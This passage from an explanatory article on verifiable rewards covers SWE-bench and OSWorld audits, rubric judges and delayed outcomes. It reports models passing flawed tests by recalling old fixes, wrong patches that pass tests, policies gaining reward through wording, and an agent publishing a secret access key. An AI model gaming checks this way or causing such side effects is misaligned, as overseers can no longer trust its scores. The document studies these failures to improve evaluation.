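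| Instructions with countable constraints | word counts, required phrases, format | milliseconds | whether the text is any good |
| Puzzles and games | the rules, or the final score | milliseconds for a puzzle, a whole match for a game | little in a puzzle; in a game, whether the opponent was weak |
| Factual questions | short answer against a stored one | milliseconds, or one call to a judge | outdated references, false claims around a right answer |
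| Computer use | final files, records and settings | minutes to hours for the attempt | harmful steps that leave the scored state intact |
| Laboratory science | instrument readings | often hours to weeks, plus materials | properties that nobody measured, wider conclusions |
| Long-form advice or writing | a judge's score on a rubric | one or more model calls | anything the rubric omits, later effects on the reader |

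Some puzzles can be verified without a stored answer. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can check whether a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, so it can rank any two solutions even though nobody knows the best one. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems like this by generating candidate programs and keeping the ones that score well.

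A matching result is weaker evidence of correctness for a database query than for a short-answer mathematics problem. If a user asks for customers over 18 and the model's query also includes those who are exactly 18, it returns the same rows as a correct query on any database without an 18-year-old customer. Running both queries on several databases, including one with an 18-year-old customer, would catch the mistake. The reference queries also need checking. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions paired with database queries.

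Factual questions can be much harder to answer than to check. Answering a question from BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, often requires a model to look through hundreds of websites, while someone given the answer can quickly search to check whether it meets the question's conditions. This advantage disappears when the response is an essay, since checking every claim may take longer than writing it.

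Formal proof has the most reliable check in the table. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank it highest, above program tests, physical measurements and, at the bottom, a model's opinion of its own work. They grade each claim separately. A system may have a flawless proof and still rely on a language model's judgement to translate the original problem into a formal statement. That translation is a serious source of error. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings included statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. When another system translated answers into formal statements and then proved them, only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

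### Programming and the SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code as it stood before the fix. A program then runs two groups of hidden tests on the model's change. The first group fails on the old code and should now pass, and the second checks that everything else still works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers. Three engineers reviewed each problem.

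OpenAI later had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. One problem is to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour beyond what was described. One problem in a mathematics library describes a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

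OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That figure corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362.

Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for, but the model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter appeared around version 4.1 of the software. As a training reward, a test like this would favour memory over skill. If sixteen rollouts all fixed the bug but only one used the expected name, GRPO would give that rollout an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen a negative advantage.

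OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. Investigator agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and confirmed 200 (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post reporting a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

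Models can sometimes pass broken tasks. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200, it must have passed at least 56. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original fix, and some of the tests were too lenient. The engineers named low coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass, as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

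Gupta and Joshi describe a more direct test for false acceptances. An automated attacker searched for code changes that were known to be wrong but would still pass, and found them for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. The benchmark's strict tests also reject some correct fixes. OpenAI explains that these tests were meant to validate one particular change, not to define what every correct solution must do. A developer who reuses such tests as a reward should at least include in the prompt every name the tests depend on.

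### Computer use and the OSWorld 2.0 scores

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through screenshots, clicks and typed commands. A fairly cheap program usually checks the result by inspecting files, records and settings, so most of the cost comes from the attempt. The OSWorld 2.0 benchmark has 108 long tasks, such as filing a travel expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours and that one attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $72. At that price, a training step with 512 rollouts, the number used for R1-Zero, would cost about $37,000, although a developer training its own model would pay for computing time instead of the list price.

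Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the benchmark scores them in two ways. With *s<sub>i</sub>* for the share of available credit that the agent earned on task *i*, *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that explore unfamiliar software, writes the two scores as

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s_i = 1]$$

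The binary score counts only fully completed tasks. The table shows both scores for five models. The figures for the last two come from their developers' paper, *Qwen-CUA* (2026). The final column, calculated from the other two, gives the average credit on tasks the agent did not complete.

| Model | Binary | Partial | Average credit on incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
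| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% | 37% |

The choice of score can change the ranking. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit but completes clearly fewer tasks. The two scores differ because an agent fails a task if it misses one checkpoint. If an agent passed each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints 95% of the time, independently of the others, its partial score would be 95% and its binary score 25%.

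In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% for Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Tabbit's summary of OpenAI's results table, 72.6% is a partial score, so the comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%, not the 20.6% of tasks it completed in June. Even the comparison with 54.8% is loose, because OpenAI used an August release of the benchmark and its offline set, which has 82 of the 108 tasks. With a partial score of 72.6%, Astra could have completed anywhere from none of the tasks, if it earned 72.6% of the credit on each, to 72.6% of them, if it earned full credit on some and none on the rest.

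The binary score is more relevant to a user who needs the expense claim filed. Partial credit is more useful in training, because most groups of attempts would contain no successes under a binary reward. It can still be misleading if an agent earns most of the credit from the easy steps and never finishes the task.

Wrong verdicts also affect these tests. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, had language models and people review 150 attempts that five earlier benchmarks had marked as failures. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in 7 the task itself was broken, so 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. One task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery. The results varied with the type of check:

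| Benchmark | Attempts reviewed | Valid work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (first version) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

WorkArena checks specific records and fields in business software, where there is little doubt about the right final state. AssistantBench uses the live web, and its agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHA pages. The samples are small, and Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so they couldn't count incorrect work that had passed.

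Before release, the OSWorld 2.0 team looked for checkers that accepted wrong results or rejected correct ones. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the checker tests only the stops, an agent could get credit for a driving route. The task score still doesn't capture some harm. In one run, an agent successfully uploaded a software project but published a secret access key along with it. The benchmark covers such side effects in separate safety reports.

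### Laboratory measurements

In a self-driving laboratory, a robot makes a sample, an instrument measures it, and software uses the result to choose the next sample. Ding and colleagues describe a system that varies the composition and processing of thin films to improve how well electric charge moves through them. The measurement determines how a film is rated, even if the software predicted better performance, so the check is independent of the model's prediction, as a verifiable reward requires.

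A robot's measurement applies only to the property measured in that sample. It doesn't establish that the same relationship between composition and property holds outside the range the robot tried. Identifying a new material is harder than measuring one property, because two materials can look the same to every instrument the robot uses. Researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic system, had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but others later questioned how it had identified them.

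Physical experiments are also far too slow for training like R1-Zero's. Its 5.3 million rollouts would take about 600 years in a laboratory that tested one sample an hour. Self-driving laboratories therefore use statistical models of the results so far to choose each experiment. Developers can also replace the experiment with a learned simulator, which is fast and usually accurate on cases like those it was trained on. But it can make wrong predictions with high confidence on unfamiliar cases, and training may push the policy towards them. Ding and colleagues note that there is still no standard rule for when an agent should stop relying on the simulator and run the real experiment.

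### Rubrics, checklists and reference answers

Many requests have no single right answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* names creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks, where the quality of a response can depend on context, preferences or long-term consequences. Developers can still write down what a good response should contain and have a language model judge whether it does. With a weight *w<sub>k</sub>* for each criterion and a verdict *c<sub>k</sub>* of 0 or 1 from the judge, a typical rubric reward is

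$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A checklist is a rubric made up of narrow yes-or-no questions. OSWorld 2.0 uses checklists where a program can't decide, for instance whether an email suits its context. Its builders tested each judging prompt on correct results and on wrong ones that resembled them, and kept only prompts that were consistently accurate. They also limited checklists to at most half of any one task's score. Checklists account for 11.53% of the total score, so even if every judge's verdict were wrong, the partial score would be off by at most 11.53 points.

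Another option is to store a reference answer. The judge can compare the response with it, or the training software can reward the probability the policy assigns to it. An open question has many good answers, and the reference is only one of them, but it still gives the judge a basis for comparison. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without references wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Training with such a judge would discourage correct responses to the problems where they are rare.

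Rubric rewards can fail because the judge applies the criteria wrongly or because the criteria are wrong. Suppose a user asks what to do about a mole that has changed colour. The rubric gives 5 points for advice to see a doctor soon, 3 for a list of warning signs and 2 for clear writing. One response suggests mentioning the mole at next year's check-up, and the judge awards the 5 points. A better judge would fix this error. Another response meets all three criteria but also recommends burning the mole off at home. A judge that applies every criterion correctly gives it 10 out of 10. A response that only tells the user clearly to see a doctor soon gets 7, so training would favour the dangerous advice. To fix this, the developer has to change the rubric, for example by subtracting points for harmful suggestions.

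The clearest evidence of how bad judges affect training comes from tasks with right answers, because researchers can measure the damage. In programming experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with a 4-billion-parameter judge stalled at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter judge. In another study, a judge fine-tuned to check answers worked at first, but from about step 450 its rewards no longer tracked the true results. In the worst case, a model that normally scores reasoning steps judged whole responses, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with it fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K.

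Such a judge may partly reward how a response is worded. In another experiment, researchers trained a policy against a step-scoring model, then rephrased the policy's responses and scored them again. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so that part of the gain evidently came from the wording. Testing a sample of responses this way takes little effort, and it also works for open-ended tasks, where there is no true score to compare with.

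Bad criteria can do similar damage even when the checker applies them correctly. In Arunkumar and colleagues' access-rule experiment, one checker rewarded any explanation that contained enough of the relevant features, however many irrelevant ones it added. The checker applied that rule exactly, but the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 in one run and 0.639 in another. The SWE-bench test that requires `get_annotation` has the same kind of fault, because it checks for the wrong thing even though the program runs it correctly.

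To find out whether the judge model or the rubric is at fault, a developer can have experts evaluate the same responses twice. The experts first score the responses with the rubric, and any disagreement with the model's verdicts suggests that the judge is at fault. They then say which responses are better without using the rubric. If these preferences conflict with their own rubric scores, the criteria need work. Experts also disagree with one another, so each comparison needs at least two of them.

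### Late and unobservable outcomes

A model that helps design a clinical trial can't be rewarded for the trial's result, because the result doesn't exist yet. Ding and colleagues report that developers of such systems check the reasoning instead. The system has to show which features led to its prediction or link each conclusion to evidence.

When a system cites its evidence, a reviewer can confirm that the evidence exists and that the conclusion doesn't obviously contradict it. This catches invented sources and careless reading, but not every wrong conclusion. A system may point to a real shadow on a chest X-ray and still name the wrong disease. It may also correctly sort every study it finds into those for and against a treatment and still reach the wrong verdict, perhaps because studies with disappointing results were never published.

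As another substitute, a developer can ask the model to predict the results of finished trials and check the predictions immediately. However, the model may have read the results during pre-training, much as GPT-5.2 recalled details of old software fixes. Trials that ended after its training data was collected avoid this problem, but there are far fewer of them, and they still can't show what would have happened under a different design.

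Early indicators can stand in for outcomes that take a long time to observe. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink within months, although patients care more about how long they live. A business assistant may get a rating from the user on the same day, although it takes a year to find out whether the advice was right. An indicator that predicted the later outcome accurately before training may stop doing so once a policy learns to raise it, so developers need to keep collecting the later outcomes and comparing them with the indicator. Where no good indicator exists, people can judge a proposed decision before anyone acts on it, as Ought recommends for long-range forecasts and policy.

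Most of these tasks also have parts that a program can check straight away. For a trial plan, it can recompute the number of patients needed, compare the doses with safety limits and confirm that the cited studies exist. Developers can use these checks as verifiable rewards, but a plan can pass them all even if the drug doesn't work.
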